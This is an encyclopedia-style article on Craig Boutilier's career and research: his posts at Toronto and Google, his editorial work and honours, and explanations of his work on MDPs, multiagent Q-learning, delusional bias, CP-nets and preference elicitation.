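# Craig Boutilier: career and research from Toronto to Google

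## Career: posts, company, editorial work and honours

Craig Boutilier is a Canadian computer scientist and a Principal Scientist at Google. He took his doctorate at the University of Toronto in 1992, taught at the University of British Columbia (UBC) and then at Toronto, and joined Google in January 2015. Most of his work concerns how a machine should decide on people's behalf when it is unsure of both the state of the world and what those people want. In *Craig Boutilier's Research Interests*, he describes his subject as decision making under uncertainty "in all of its guises", meaning both the theory of how one ought to decide and the methods a program can use to work out the answer.

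### Basic concepts

*Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is for a person, which lets a program compare outcomes and average over them. For example, a warm house and a low heating bill both raise a resident's utility, so a thermostat needs a measure of how much of one the resident would give up for the other. When it is uncertain whether the night will be cold, the thermostat can calculate each action's *expected utility* by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. It can then take the action with the highest expected utility.

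Heating a house takes many decisions, and each one affects the next. The standard model for such problems is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward R(s, a) for taking a in s. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state. In the most common version, the best policy maximises the expected value of R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A program that has all the probabilities and rewards can compute a good policy in advance. A program that lacks them can use *reinforcement learning*, in which it learns a good policy from the rewards that follow its own actions.

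All of this assumes that the resident's utility is known, but usually nobody has written it down. *Preference elicitation* means choosing questions to ask a person in order to learn enough about their preferences to decide well for them. The questions should stop at enough because answering takes time and patience, and many details of a person's taste would never change the decision. A *recommender system* is software that chooses which items, such as videos or products, to show to each user. It has the thermostat's two difficulties on a far larger scale, since it has only partial information about each user's tastes and the user's response to what it shows is uncertain.

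### University posts

Boutilier's doctoral adviser was the AI logician Raymond Reiter, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Craig Edgar Boutilier*. Reiter was a founder of the formal study of default reasoning, which deals with conclusions that normally hold but have exceptions, such as that a bird flies unless it turns out to be a penguin. Boutilier began in the same area and also worked on belief revision, the question of which beliefs to give up when new information contradicts them. He assigns all of this to "a past research life" on his Toronto home page, *Craig Boutilier*.

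He started teaching at UBC in 1991, a year before he received his doctorate, and rose from assistant to associate professor. The University of Toronto's *Craig Boutilier's Academic Biography* lists him as a visiting professor at Toronto in 1997–98 and at Brown University in 1998, and as a consulting professor at Stanford from 1998 to 2000. He returned to Toronto for good in 1999 but kept an adjunct post at UBC until 2010.

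At Toronto he held a Tier I Canada Research Chair in Adaptive Decision Making for Intelligent Systems. Tier I is the senior level of a federal programme that funds research professorships. He chaired the Department of Computer Science from 2004 to 2010. He was a visiting professor at Carnegie Mellon University in 2008–09 and at Université Paris-Dauphine in the spring of 2011.

From 2001 to 2010, well before he joined Google, he sat on the technical advisory board of CombineNet, a company that ran complex auctions for corporate buyers. Its business was closely related to his research on preference elicitation, because running an auction requires finding out what participants want and how much they want it.

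### Granata Decision Systems and the move to Google

In 2012 Boutilier and his doctoral student Tyler Lu founded Granata Decision Systems. The company's product was related to Lu's research on group decisions in which the members' preferences are only partly known. The University of Toronto's *UTEST program bends career road for Granata Decision Systems' founders* (2015) describes a software platform for real-time optimisation and scenario analysis, intended for large, data-heavy marketing problems and for decisions by groups and organisations. Granata belonged to the first intake of UTEST, an incubator that the university ran with MaRS Innovation, a body that commercialises research. UTEST gave idea-stage companies seed funding, mentoring and a year's office space.

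Boutilier's biography and the University of Toronto's announcement both date the start-up from 2012, but his own list of professional duties, the university's *Various journals, conferences, and organizations with which I have some association*, gives 2013. That date appears in a note on why he had cut back his conference work, so it may mark when the company began to take up much of his time.

In January 2015 the university announced that both founders had "joined Google". The announcement did not mention a purchase, price or terms, and it already described Granata's platform in the past tense. BrainStation's headline, *Google Acquihires Granata Decision Systems*, implied that Google had bought the company mainly to hire its staff. But the article repeats the university's text almost word for word and gives no other sign of a purchase. The evidence supports saying that Boutilier and Lu went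 to work for Google, but it does not settle whether Google bought their company.

Boutilier joined Google's Machine Intelligence group in Mountain View, California, in January 2015 and remained a professor at Toronto through January 2017. Google Research's *Craig Boutilier* lists the professorship as "on leave", so he probably worked full-time at Google for those two years while the university kept his post open, and then gave it up. His current work at Google centres on sequential decisions, the kind that MDPs model, and has expanded to include large language models and other generative models.

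### Editorial and conference work

Boutilier has edited the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR), one of the main journals in his field. Volunteers run JAIR, which has published its papers free online since its first article in August 1993. An associate helps the editor-in-chief manage the journal, then takes over the senior post for a two-year term. JAIR's *Volume 44 MastHead* lists Boutilier as associate to Shlomo Zilberstein, whose term covered 2011 and 2012. JAIR's *Volume 49 MastHead* lists him as editor-in-chief, with Dan Roth as associate, and he still held the post for volume 50, which dblp's *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research, Volume 50* dates to May 2014. Given the two-year terms, he would have been editor-in-chief in 2013 and 2014, while he was building Granata. For volume 49, he led 36 associate editors and an editorial board of nearly ninety, including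 his former student Scott Sanner.

He was also an associate editor of JAIR and of three other journals, which cover machine learning, multiagent systems, and the overlap between economics and computing. He guest-edited two issues of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, one on multiagent systems in 1997 with Yoav Shoham and Michael Wellman, and one on planning with incomplete information in 2003 with Thomas Dean and Sven Koenig.

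Boutilier was program chair of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, the specialist meeting for probabilistic reasoning, in 2000. In 2009 he held the same post at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), which dates from 1969 and covers the whole field. A program chair is responsible for choosing the papers that a conference presents. The role is unusually important in computer science because researchers publish much of their best work at conferences.

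The 2009 meeting, in Pasadena, received 1,291 papers and accepted 331 of them, or 25.6 percent, as Boutilier reported in IJCAI's *Preface* (2009). Three committee members read each paper, so the 600 or so reviewers wrote nearly 3,900 reviews, about six each. Authors could then reply to the preliminary reviews, for instance to correct a misunderstanding. The 91 senior committee members led the discussion of each paper and recommended a decision, and 22 area chairs met in person to make the final decisions. In its call for papers, IJCAI (2008) gave authors from 17 to 20 March 2009 to respond and promised decisions by 31 March, which left eleven days for the discussions, recommendations and area chairs' meeting. Boutilier was also chairing his department at the time, and his visiting year at Carnegie Mellon fell in the same period.

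He served on the executive council of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) from 2000 to 2003 and as an IJCAI trustee from 2007 to 2011. He will be conference chair of IJCAI-28, the thirty-seventh in the series. The conference chair is responsible for the event as a whole, and the program chair is a separate post.

### Fellowships and awards

Boutilier is a fellow of AAAI, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Royal Society of Canada, the national academy. The AAAI and ACM citations reflect his move from logic towards decision making. AAAI elected him in 2006, and his citation in *Outstanding researchers recognized for their contributions to AI* (2006) lists default reasoning and belief revision, the subjects of his early work in logic, before the "decision-theoretic foundations of AI". ACM (2012) made him a fellow six years later for "knowledge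 representation and computational decision making".

In 2018 Boutilier received the Autonomous Agents Research Award from SIGAI, ACM's special interest group on artificial intelligence. The selection committee credited him with "seminal contributions" to decision making under uncertainty, game theory, and computational social choice, which uses the tools of computer science to study voting and other group decisions (ACM SIGAI, 2018). It called him a pioneer in bringing ideas from decision theory to new areas, including planning, reinforcement learning, voting, the siting of facilities, and recommender systems. In social choice, it singled out his computational tools and his attention to realistic models of people's preferences. It also praised him as a teacher and mentor.

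Boutilier received UBC's Killam Teaching Award in 1997. His research honours include an Isaac Walton Killam Research Fellowship and an IBM Faculty Award, both received by the time he was department chair. Between 2009 and 2023, he and his co-authors won five prizes for individual papers on preferences, planning, reinforcement learning and voting.

### Students and collaborators

The doctoral theses that Boutilier supervised reflect his interests over fifteen years fairly well. Three terms need explaining. A partially observable MDP is an MDP in which the decision maker must infer the state from imperfect signals. Mechanism design is the design of rules, such as those of an auction, that lead to good results even when every participant is self-interested. A coalition is a group of agents who agree to act together. The table draws on the University of Toronto's *Craig Boutilier's Current and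 Recent Students*, with the two UBC degrees from the Mathematics Genealogy Project.

| Student | Doctorate | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Dearden | UBC, 2000 | MDPs for planning and learning; exploration guided by uncertainty |
| Bob Price | UBC, 2003 | Faster reinforcement learning through imitation |
| Pascal Poupart | Toronto, 2005 | Solving large partially observable MDPs |
| Georgios Chalkiadakis | Toronto, 2007 | Reinforcement learning among several agents; coalitions |
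| Nathanael Hyafil | Toronto, 2007 | Mechanisms in which participants reveal only part of their preferences |
| Scott Sanner | Toronto, 2008 | Planning over objects and the relations between them |
| Bowen Hui | Toronto, 2011 | Software that adapts its help and its interface to the user |
| Darius Braziunas | Toronto, 2012 | Representing and eliciting utility functions |
| Kevin Regan | Toronto, 2013 | Eliciting the rewards of an MDP from a person |
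| Laurent Charlin | Toronto, 2014 | Matching problems with partly known preferences |

The early theses are about how to plan or learn when the rewards are given. Starting with Hyafil's, most are about how to find out what people want. Charlin, whom Boutilier co-supervised with Rich Zemel, also built the Toronto Paper Matching System, a widely used tool that pairs submitted papers with suitable reviewers. Six more doctoral students, including Lu, worked mostly on voting, matching and social networks during Boutilier's last years at Toronto.

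Jesse Hoey was a postdoctoral researcher in the group from 2004 to 2006. He split his time between the department and the Toronto Rehabilitation Institute and worked on assistive technology. Paolo Viappiani, a postdoctoral researcher in the group from 2008 to 2010, studied how a system should choose a set of recommendations and how it should handle a user's unreliable answers.

Boutilier's co-authors outside the group changed with his topics. He wrote his best-known paper on preferences with David Poole and Holger Hoos from UBC, Ronen Brafman and Carmel Domshlak. Toward the end of the CombineNet years he wrote on auctions, several times on the sale of advertising, with a group that included the company's founder, Tuomas Sandholm, and David Parkes of Harvard. Harvard's *Boutilier, Craig* lists their joint work. He then wrote papers on voting with Lu, Ariel Procaccia and Ioannis Caragiannis.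 At Google, he and Lu wrote a prize-winning paper on reinforcement learning with Dale Schuurmans in 2018. His most frequent recent co-author is Guy Tennenholtz, who worked on at least six of his papers from 2025 and 2026. Ofer Meshi, Jihwan Jeong and Moonkyung Ryu have also worked with him repeatedly. He published a paper on preference elicitation with Sandholm, Meshi and Carlos Martin at IJCAI in 2024.

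## Planning and learning under uncertainty

### Default reasoning and belief revision

Ordinary logic handles sentences like "birds normally fly" badly. If the sentence means that all birds fly, a single penguin makes it false. In ordinary logic, adding premises also never invalidates an earlier conclusion, so a program that had concluded that Tweety the bird flies could not retract this when told that Tweety is a penguin.

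In his doctoral thesis, *Conditional Logics for Default Reasoning and Belief Revision* (1992), Boutilier gave such sentences a meaning in terms of possible worlds. A possible world is a complete description of how things might be, and a ranking orders the worlds from most to least normal. "If A, then normally B" is true when B holds in all the most normal worlds where A holds. A ranking for Tweety could have three levels:

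- **Level 0, the most normal:** Tweety is not a penguin, and if Tweety is a bird, it flies.
- **Level 1:** Tweety is a bird that does not fly, whether a penguin or not.
- **Level 2:** Tweety is a penguin that flies.

The most normal worlds in which Tweety is a bird are at level 0, and Tweety flies in all of them. The most normal worlds in which Tweety is a penguin are at level 1, and it flies in none of them. "Birds normally fly" and "penguins normally do not fly" are therefore both true.

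The same ranking can guide belief revision if it measures how plausible an agent finds each world. When the agent learns A, it considers the most plausible worlds where A holds and believes whatever is true in all of them. An agent that knows only that Tweety is a bird believes that Tweety flies and is not a penguin. If the agent then learns that Tweety is a penguin, no level 0 world fits, so the agent considers the penguin worlds at level 1. It gives up both beliefs but still believes that Tweety is a bird.

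"If A, then normally B" and "on learning A, the agent would believe B" are tested the same way, by checking whether B holds in all the best-ranked worlds where A holds. The thesis therefore calls the two kinds of reasoning "remarkably similar" at a formal level. The rankings still mean different things, because an agent can believe that a particular case is abnormal. For example, a vet who has just examined a canary with a broken wing believes that it cannot fly, but also that birds normally can.

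In *Conditional Logics of Normality as Modal Systems* (1990), Boutilier had already shown that conditional logics of normality are equivalent to extensions of S4, a standard logic of necessity and possibility. S4 assumes that the relation between worlds is transitive and relates every world to itself, which is also true of "at least as normal as". *A Logic for Revision and Subjunctive Queries* (1992) similarly connected belief revision to established logic. Its logic captures and extends the AGM model, the classic theory of rational belief change, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson.

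The AGM model puts few constraints on how the ranking should change, which matters when a second surprise follows the first. In *Iterated Revision and Minimal Change of Conditional Beliefs* (1995), Boutilier proposed changing as few of the agent's conditional beliefs as possible. The most plausible worlds that fit the news move to the front, and all the others keep their order. This can make an agent forget too much. Suppose an agent has no opinion about an animal, then learns that the animal is a bird, and then that it is red. If the agent now learns that the animal is not a bird, it also stops believing that the animal is red, because the news about colour moved only the red birds forward and left the red non-birds level with all other non-birds.

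### From rankings to Markov decision processes

A ranking orders possible worlds but does not measure the distances between them. An airline could use one to conclude that engines normally work, but it would need probabilities and utilities to decide whether the small chance of a failure justifies delaying a flight. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999) surveyed work on bringing both into planning, the branch of AI that works out courses of action. Classical planners looked for a sequence of actions that was certain to reach a goal. Decision-theoretic planners also had to handle actions with uncertain effects, incomplete information, and differences in quality between plans that reach the goal.

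MDPs supply a common model for these problems. The value V\*(s) of a state is the expected total of discounted rewards that the best policy earns from there, and it satisfies the *Bellman equation*, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V\*(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′) ]

The value of a state is the reward for the best action now plus the discounted average value of the states that action may lead to. *Value iteration* starts with a rough value for every state, repeatedly uses this equation to improve the values, and stops when they hardly change. In each state, the best policy takes the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted average future value.

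The large number of states makes planning difficult. A problem with 20 yes-or-no variables has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states, and each additional variable doubles that number. With 20 variables, a full table of transition probabilities for a single action would have 2⁴⁰ entries, about a trillion.

### Grouping states that have the same value

Many of those states differ only in ways that don't affect the decision. *SPUDD* (1999), by Hoey, St-Aubin and colleagues, gives a small example in which a factory agent must connect two parts. Eight yes-or-no variables make 256 states, but the reward depends on only two of the variables. It is 10 if the parts are connected and painted, 5 if they are connected but unpainted, and 0 otherwise. Bolting has a 0.9 probability of connecting parts that are ready for it, and an existing connection also has a 0.9 probability of surviving the action.

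With γ = 0.9, bolting is worth 10 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 18.1 over this step and the next if the parts are already connected and painted, and 9.05 if they are connected but unpainted. If the parts are unconnected but ready for bolting, it is worth 8.1 if they are painted and 4.05 if not. It is worth 0 in every other state. These five values cover all 256 states, so a program that can find the groups does five calculations instead of 256.

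In *Stochastic Dynamic Programming with Factored Representations* (2000), Boutilier, Dearden and Goldszmidt used decision trees to group states. Each branching point tests one variable, and each leaf holds a number. The program starts with trees for the rewards and for the effects of each action. It uses these to determine which variables can affect later value, and builds a new value tree in each round of value iteration. It needs only one calculation per leaf, however many states the leaf covers.

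If a value depends on whether *a or b or c* is true, a tree has three ways to reach "yes" and needs a separate copy of everything that follows for each one. A *decision diagram* merges the identical copies. SPUDD ("stochastic planning using decision diagrams") runs value iteration on such diagrams. In the factory example, the chance that the parts are connected after bolting takes 128 numbers in a table and 12 leaves in a tree, but only two in a diagram.

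Hoey and colleagues compared SPUDD with the tree method on larger factory problems. The node counts in the table are the numbers of branching points in the final value function.

| Yes-or-no variables | States | SPUDD: time | SPUDD: nodes | Trees: time | Trees: nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 131,072 | 78 s | 828 | 2,188 s | 9,513 |
| 21 | 2.1 million | 279 s | 2,169 | 15,431 s | 44,304 |
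| 25 | 33.6 million | 3,609 s | 4,711 | 112,760 s | 193,318 |
| 28 | 268 million | 14,652 s | 7,431 | not run | not run |

The node counts are better evidence than the times, because the two programs differed in many details besides the use of diagrams. The figure of 268 million states somewhat overstates the problem's size. Diagrams accept only yes-or-no variables, so the researchers had to split each three-valued variable into two, which created states that can never occur. The original problem had 63.7 million states, still far too many for ordinary value iteration, which ran out of memory on the larger problems. On the smallest problem, however, ordinary value iteration finished in 895 seconds, less than half the time of the tree method, so building trees can take more time than it saves.

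Grouping fails when few states share a value. Hoey and colleagues tested a problem in which the best policy passes through every state in turn, like a binary counter, and each state has a different value. SPUDD's running time grew exponentially, as it does for ordinary value iteration. The diagrams only added overhead, and with 12 variables SPUDD took up to ten times as long as value iteration. St-Aubin, Hoey and Boutilier addressed this problem in *APRICODD* (2000) by merging values that are close but not equal, which saves time and memory but makes the policy slightly worse.

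Diagrams do not help when the number of variables grows with the number of objects. A delivery company with 100 parcels and 10 cities needs 1,000 yes-or-no variables just to record which parcel is where. In *Symbolic Dynamic Programming for First-Order MDPs*, Boutilier, his former adviser Reiter, and Price (2001) replaced the variables with logical formulas about objects. The formula "some parcel is in Paris" describes a group of states no matter how many parcels there are. Their method carries out value iteration on such formulas without listing the states. The formulas can grow too large to handle, so Sanner and Boutilier turned to approximations in *Practical Solution Techniques for First-order MDPs* (2009). This article won the 2014 Prominent Paper Award of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, according to Boutilier's *Research Papers available online*. Khardon and Sanner (2017) write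 in *Stochastic Planning and Lifted Inference* that the 2001 method grew into a line of research with a rich literature.

Boutilier also worked with Alex Mihailidis's group to use MDPs in systems that monitor people with dementia during everyday activities and prompt them when they need help. One such system used video to guide people through washing their hands.

### Learning to cooperate

All these planners are given the probabilities and rewards. A reinforcement learner has to discover them, which is harder when another learner is changing its behaviour at the same time. In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) studied this problem in games where all players receive the same reward. In 2023, the paper won an award for its influence.

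They used a simple form of *Q-learning*, which estimates the value Q(a) of each action a. After an action earns reward r, the learner moves its estimate for that action part of the way towards r. An *independent learner* keeps estimates for its own actions only and ignores the other player. A *joint-action learner* observes both players' actions and keeps an estimate for each combination. It also counts how often the other player has chosen each action, and uses these frequencies to predict that player's next action.

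In one of the games, each of two players chooses left, middle or right. Both then receive the amount in the table.

| | Partner: left | Partner: middle | Partner: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 10 | 0 | −100 |
| **Middle** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Right** | −100 | 0 | 10 |

The players do best when both choose left or both choose right. Early in training, they are mostly experimenting, so each faces a partner that picks all three actions about equally often. Left then earns (10 + 0 − 100) / 3 = −30 on average, as does right, while middle earns (0 + 2 + 0) / 3, or about 0.67. Both players begin to favour middle, and its average payoff soon rises as they choose it more often. Against a partner that plays middle nine times in ten and splits the rest evenly, middle earns 1.8 and left earns −4.5. The players therefore settle on middle and earn 2 instead of the 10 available. Any penalty worse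 than −8 is enough to make middle look best early in training.

Joint-action learners make the same choice, even though they know that left with left yields 10, because they weigh each combination by how likely the partner is to play its part and so arrive at the same averages. In a simpler game without penalties, they coordinated only slightly faster than independent learners. Claus and Boutilier proved that, if exploration fades in a suitable way, both kinds of learner almost surely end up in an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its action alone. Middle with middle is an equilibrium, so the players may still end up with a poor result. They may also need a very long time to reach an equilibrium, because as they explore less, they take longer to leave a poor position.

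Their remedy was optimism, meaning that a joint-action learner judges an action partly by the best reward it could bring if the partner cooperated. In tests with a penalty of −10, pure optimism did badly because the players failed to coordinate on one of the two best results. When the learner also considered its partner's past behaviour, the pair reached one of the best results every time. Claus and Boutilier called these experiments preliminary, and the method works only for learners that can see each other's actions.

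Later researchers adopted the games and the distinction between the two kinds of learner as standard tools. They also improved independent learners. "Lenient" learners, for example, ignore many low rewards early in training, when a partner's exploration often causes them. Many later systems combine the two approaches by using all the players' actions during training and then having each player act on its own information.

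### Delusional bias in Q-learning

Twenty years later, Boutilier returned to Q-learning and identified a flaw that affects even a single learner. The method estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. When the action brings reward r and leads to state s′, the learner moves its estimate towards r plus the discount factor γ times the highest estimate in s′. If the learner stores a separate estimate for every pair of state and action, the estimates become correct with enough experience. Large problems have too many pairs for this, so programs calculate the estimates from a limited set of adjustable weights, as in a neural network.

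The weights limit not only the learner's accuracy but also its behaviour, because it chooses the action with the highest estimate and so can follow only policies that some setting of the weights produces. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier pointed out in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (2018) that the update doesn't account for this limit. It takes the best action in each next state separately, even when no allowed policy would choose all of those actions. They called the resulting error *delusional bias*.

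Their smallest example has four states in a row and two actions, which can be called "go" and "stop". Going leads to the next state, and going in state 4 ends the run with a reward of 2. Stopping ends the run with nothing, except in state 1, where it pays 0.3 and has a one in ten chance of a jump to state 4. There is no discounting. Two weights, *u* and *w*, determine all the estimates:

| State | Estimate for stop | Estimate for go |
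|---|---|---|
| 1 | *w* | 0.8*u* |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8*u* |
| 3 | 0 | −*u* |
| 4 | *w* | −*u* |

Going all the way would earn 2. But going in state 2 requires a positive *u*, and going in state 3 requires a negative one, so no allowed policy does both. The best allowed policy stops in state 1 and goes in state 4, which earns 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. Setting *u* = −2 and *w* = 0.5 produces it. Q-learning misses this solution in the following way:

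1. Suppose that *u* is negative, as the best allowed policy requires. The estimate for going in state 3 is then positive.
2. The update for going in state 2 uses that estimate as its target. To raise 0.8*u* towards the target, it pushes *u* up.
3. A higher *u* lowers −*u*, the estimate for going in states 3 and 4. The update has undermined its own justification.
4. Experience of the reward in state 4 pushes *u* back down. When the learner chooses at random half the time during training, the weights come to rest near *u* = −0.235 and *w* = 0.279.
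5. In state 4, stopping now has the higher estimate, 0.279 against 0.235. The learner stops there, gives up the reward of 2, and earns 0.3 overall instead of 0.5.

The mistake is in step 2, where the target is calculated as if the learner will go in state 3 after going in state 2. When Lu and colleagues removed the inconsistent updates, Q-learning found the best allowed policy. More data or computing time does not fix the problem, and even a larger network cannot express some combinations of choices.

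Lu and colleagues' remedy is to store several values for each state and action, each with an *information set* that records the policies for which the value is correct. When the program combines values, it keeps only the combinations that at least one allowed policy can satisfy. At the end it picks the highest value for the starting state and returns a policy from the matching set. They proved that this procedure finds the best allowed policy, both when the program is given the MDP and, under the usual sampling conditions, when it has to learn from experience. The proofs cover programs that keep a separate table entry for every state and action and use the weights only to decide which policies are allowed.

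In small grid worlds with randomly generated features, the standard methods produced policies with zero value in 19 of 20 trials, while the new planning method came close to the best possible result. Delusion can therefore be severe, but results from random features are weak evidence of how common it is in practice.

The remedy can require a lot of computation. For a linear function with d features and a choice of two actions, the worst-case bound on the work per round contains the number of states raised to the power 2d. With 1,000 states and 10 features, that is 10⁶⁰, although the real number of sets may be far smaller. Checking whether any allowed policy fits a set of choices is manageable for linear functions but NP-hard for neural networks, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. The paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference formerly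 known as NIPS, but a referee quoted in NIPS's *Non-delusional Q-learning and value-iteration* (2018) thought the algorithm too complex for immediate use on interesting problems.

*ConQUR* (Su, Ooi and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up by a team that included all three original authors, drops the guarantee to make the idea practical. It records which action each earlier update assumed and penalises the network when another action in the same state now has a higher estimate. The full version also trains several candidate networks, each trained with different assumed actions, and keeps the most promising.

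The team tested the penalty alone on 19 Atari video games. With one fixed strength for all games, it improved on standard deep Q-learning in 11 of them. They then ran the full method, ConQUR, on 59 games, starting from trained networks and retraining only the last layer. Scores rose by 189 percent on average, but two games, Venture and Elevator Action, account for about half of that. For a fairer comparison, they gave ordinary Q-learning the same extra training and the same number of candidates. ConQUR was then at least 10 percent better in 16 games, 1 to 10 percent better in 19, about the same in 16, and worse in 8. Delusion therefore seems to occur in practical systems, but removing it brought a modest gain or none in most of these games.

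By 2020, other reinforcement learning methods already had the best scores on some Atari games, and Su and colleagues did not compare ConQUR with them. They noted that delusional bias may not arise in policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly instead of deriving it from estimated values. Developers have since relied mainly on policy-gradient methods to train large language models with reinforcement learning. Delusional bias therefore matters mainly where Q-learning is still used, as in some of Boutilier's own work on recommender systems.

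## Preferences, elicitation and collective choice

The planners in the previous section all need someone to supply the rewards. In *Preference Elicitation with Subjective Features*, Boutilier (2009) called the difficulty of obtaining these rewards the "preference bottleneck". Preferences vary between people much more than the effects of actions do. For example, a flight takes the same time for every passenger, but passengers value an hour differently.

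### A logic of preferences

Boutilier's first approach to preferences used no numbers. In *Toward a Logic for Qualitative Decision Theory* (1994), he ranked possible worlds both by how normal they are and by how much the user would like them. In this logic, "Ideally B, given A" is true when B holds in all the most preferred worlds where A holds.

Preferences can then have exceptions, as defaults do. In a longer report from the same year, *Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation*, a robot's user prefers coffee, but prefers tea if the urn is empty and coffee will be delayed, and still prefers coffee if it is late at night. These statements are consistent. A robot told only to fetch coffee has no guidance when there is no coffee, whereas a robot with a ranking can work out the next best goal. But it should not settle for second best too quickly, because if it can refill the empty urn in time,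 that may be better than making tea.

The rankings are less helpful when the robot is unsure what its actions will achieve. Suppose it has time for only one trip and doesn't know whether the coffee machine works. The user likes coffee best, then tea, then nothing. A *maximax* strategy picks the action with the best possible outcome, so the robot goes to the machine. A *maximin* strategy picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad, so it makes tea. The logic can express both strategies, but the rankings give no reason to prefer one. Choosing between them would require knowing how likely the machine is to work and how much worse nothing is than tea.

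### CP-nets

Users also can't be expected to rank every outcome, because the number of outcomes multiplies with the number of features, just as the number of states does in an MDP. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2004) lets people state their preferences one feature at a time, as in "if the soup is fish, I prefer white wine, all else equal". "All else equal" means that the statement compares only dinners that differ just in the wine. The paper won the 2009 IJCAI-JAIR Best Paper Prize.

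A *CP-net*, or conditional preference network, arranges such statements in a graph. Each feature has a table of preferences, and arrows lead to it from the features on which those preferences depend. One of the paper's examples has three features:

- **Main course:** meat is better than fish.
- **Soup:** fish soup is better if the main course is meat, and vegetable soup if it is fish.
- **Wine:** white is better with fish soup, and red with vegetable soup.

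The arrows lead from main course to soup and from soup to wine. To find the best dinner, a program follows the arrows and gives each feature its best value given the earlier choices. It picks meat, then fish soup, then white wine. If meat is unavailable, it starts with fish, then picks vegetable soup and red wine. This takes one step per feature, however many possible dinners there are. The method requires a graph without cycles, and the statements in a cyclic graph may contradict one another.

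Comparing two arbitrary dinners is harder. To prove that one is better, a program has to find a chain of single changes that leads from the other dinner to it, each an improvement according to the tables. Sometimes no chain exists in either direction, as with meat, vegetable soup and white wine compared with fish, vegetable soup and red wine. The first dinner goes against the preferences for soup and wine. The second goes against only the preference for the main course, but that preference has priority because the others depend on it. The network does not determine whether violating two lower-priority preferences is worse than violating one higher-priority preference.

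Even when a chain exists, the program may not find it on the first try. In another example, a person prefers black to white for both jacket and trousers, and prefers a red shirt if the two match and a white one if they don't. The program must find out whether a black jacket, white trousers and a white shirt are better than a white jacket, white trousers and a red shirt. Starting from the second outfit, it can change the jacket to black and then the shirt to white, which proves that the first outfit is better. But if it first changes the trousers to black, which is also an improvement, it can never change them back, and it has to start again.

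The number of such paths can be huge when there are many features. If every feature has two values and depends on at most one other, the time needed for the comparison grows at most with the square of the number of features. Boutilier and colleagues proved that the comparison becomes NP-complete in some networks where features depend on several others, even if no more than one directed path connects any two features. No known method solves all such problems efficiently.

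Many applications don't need to answer the hard question. An online shop sorting its products sensibly only has to avoid placing a product above one that the customer definitely prefers. For *m* products with *n* features, this takes time proportional to at most *n* × *m*².

### Minimax regret

A CP-net does not record how strongly a person prefers one thing to another, so it cannot show how much a wrong choice would cost. Boutilier's work on minimax regret brings numbers back but accepts that many of them are unknown. Let W be the set of utility functions that fit everything the person has said, and let u(x, w) be the utility of option x if w is the true one. The maximum regret of x is the most that the person could lose by getting x instead of the best option:

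MR(x) = max over all w in W and all options x′ of [ u(x′, w) − u(x, w) ]

The program recommends the option with the smallest MR(x). For example, suppose a person's tastes depend on one unknown weight w between 0 and 1. Option A is worth w, B is worth 1 − w, and C is always worth 0.6. The program then learns that w is at least 0.5.

| Option | Utility | Maximum regret before the answer | Maximum regret after the answer |
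|---|---|---|---|
| A | w | 1 (if w = 0) | 0.1 (if w = 0.5) |
| B | 1 − w | 1 (if w = 1) | 1 (if w = 1) |
| C | 0.6 | 0.4 (if w = 0 or 1) | 0.4 (if w = 1) |

The program would recommend C before the answer and A afterwards. Under maximin, it would still recommend C after the answer, because C guarantees 0.6 and A only 0.5, even though the person might be giving up 0.4. The program could also ask whether w is at least 0.6. The answer would show which option is best, A if so and C if not. But the question can improve the result by at most 0.1, so it may not be worth the person's time.

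In *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (2006), Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues applied the idea to products with many features, some combinations of which are impossible. They reduced the number of unknowns by writing utility as a sum of terms that each involve only a few features. If 20 yes-or-no features form a chain and each term covers two neighbours, specifying the utility function takes 76 numbers instead of more than a million.

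The program narrows these numbers down by asking about gambles. It might ask whether a person would rather have a particular flat guaranteed or take a gamble with a 70 percent chance of the best flat and a 30 percent chance of the worst. If the best flat has utility 1 and the worst 0, a person who chooses the guaranteed flat values it at 0.7 or more.

Boutilier and colleagues compared several strategies for choosing the next question. "Halve largest gap" asks about the number with the widest range of possible values and has the best theoretical guarantee. "Current solution" focuses on the numbers that affect the current recommendation, and it worked much better in their experiments.

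Simulations had shown that regret-based questioning was very effective, but simulated users never misunderstand questions. In 2010, Darius Braziunas and Boutilier therefore ran a study in which 40 people used UTPREF, a system that helps students find rental accommodation. UTPREF keeps an incomplete model of the user's utility and recommends flats by minimax regret. The study examined how well this method found the best or nearly the best flats, and whether users understood and accepted minimax regret as a reason for a recommendation. It also examined whether questions with a sound basis in decision theory captured people's preferences more accurately.

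### Elicitation as a partially observable MDP

Minimax regret ignores how likely each utility function is. The earlier *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) uses those probabilities and models the whole conversation as a partially observable MDP (POMDP). The hidden state is the person's utility function, which does not change. The program can ask a question, which carries a penalty, or make a decision, which ends the conversation and earns the utility of the result. Answers may be wrong with a known probability. After each answer, the program uses Bayes' rule to update its probabilities for the possible utility functions.

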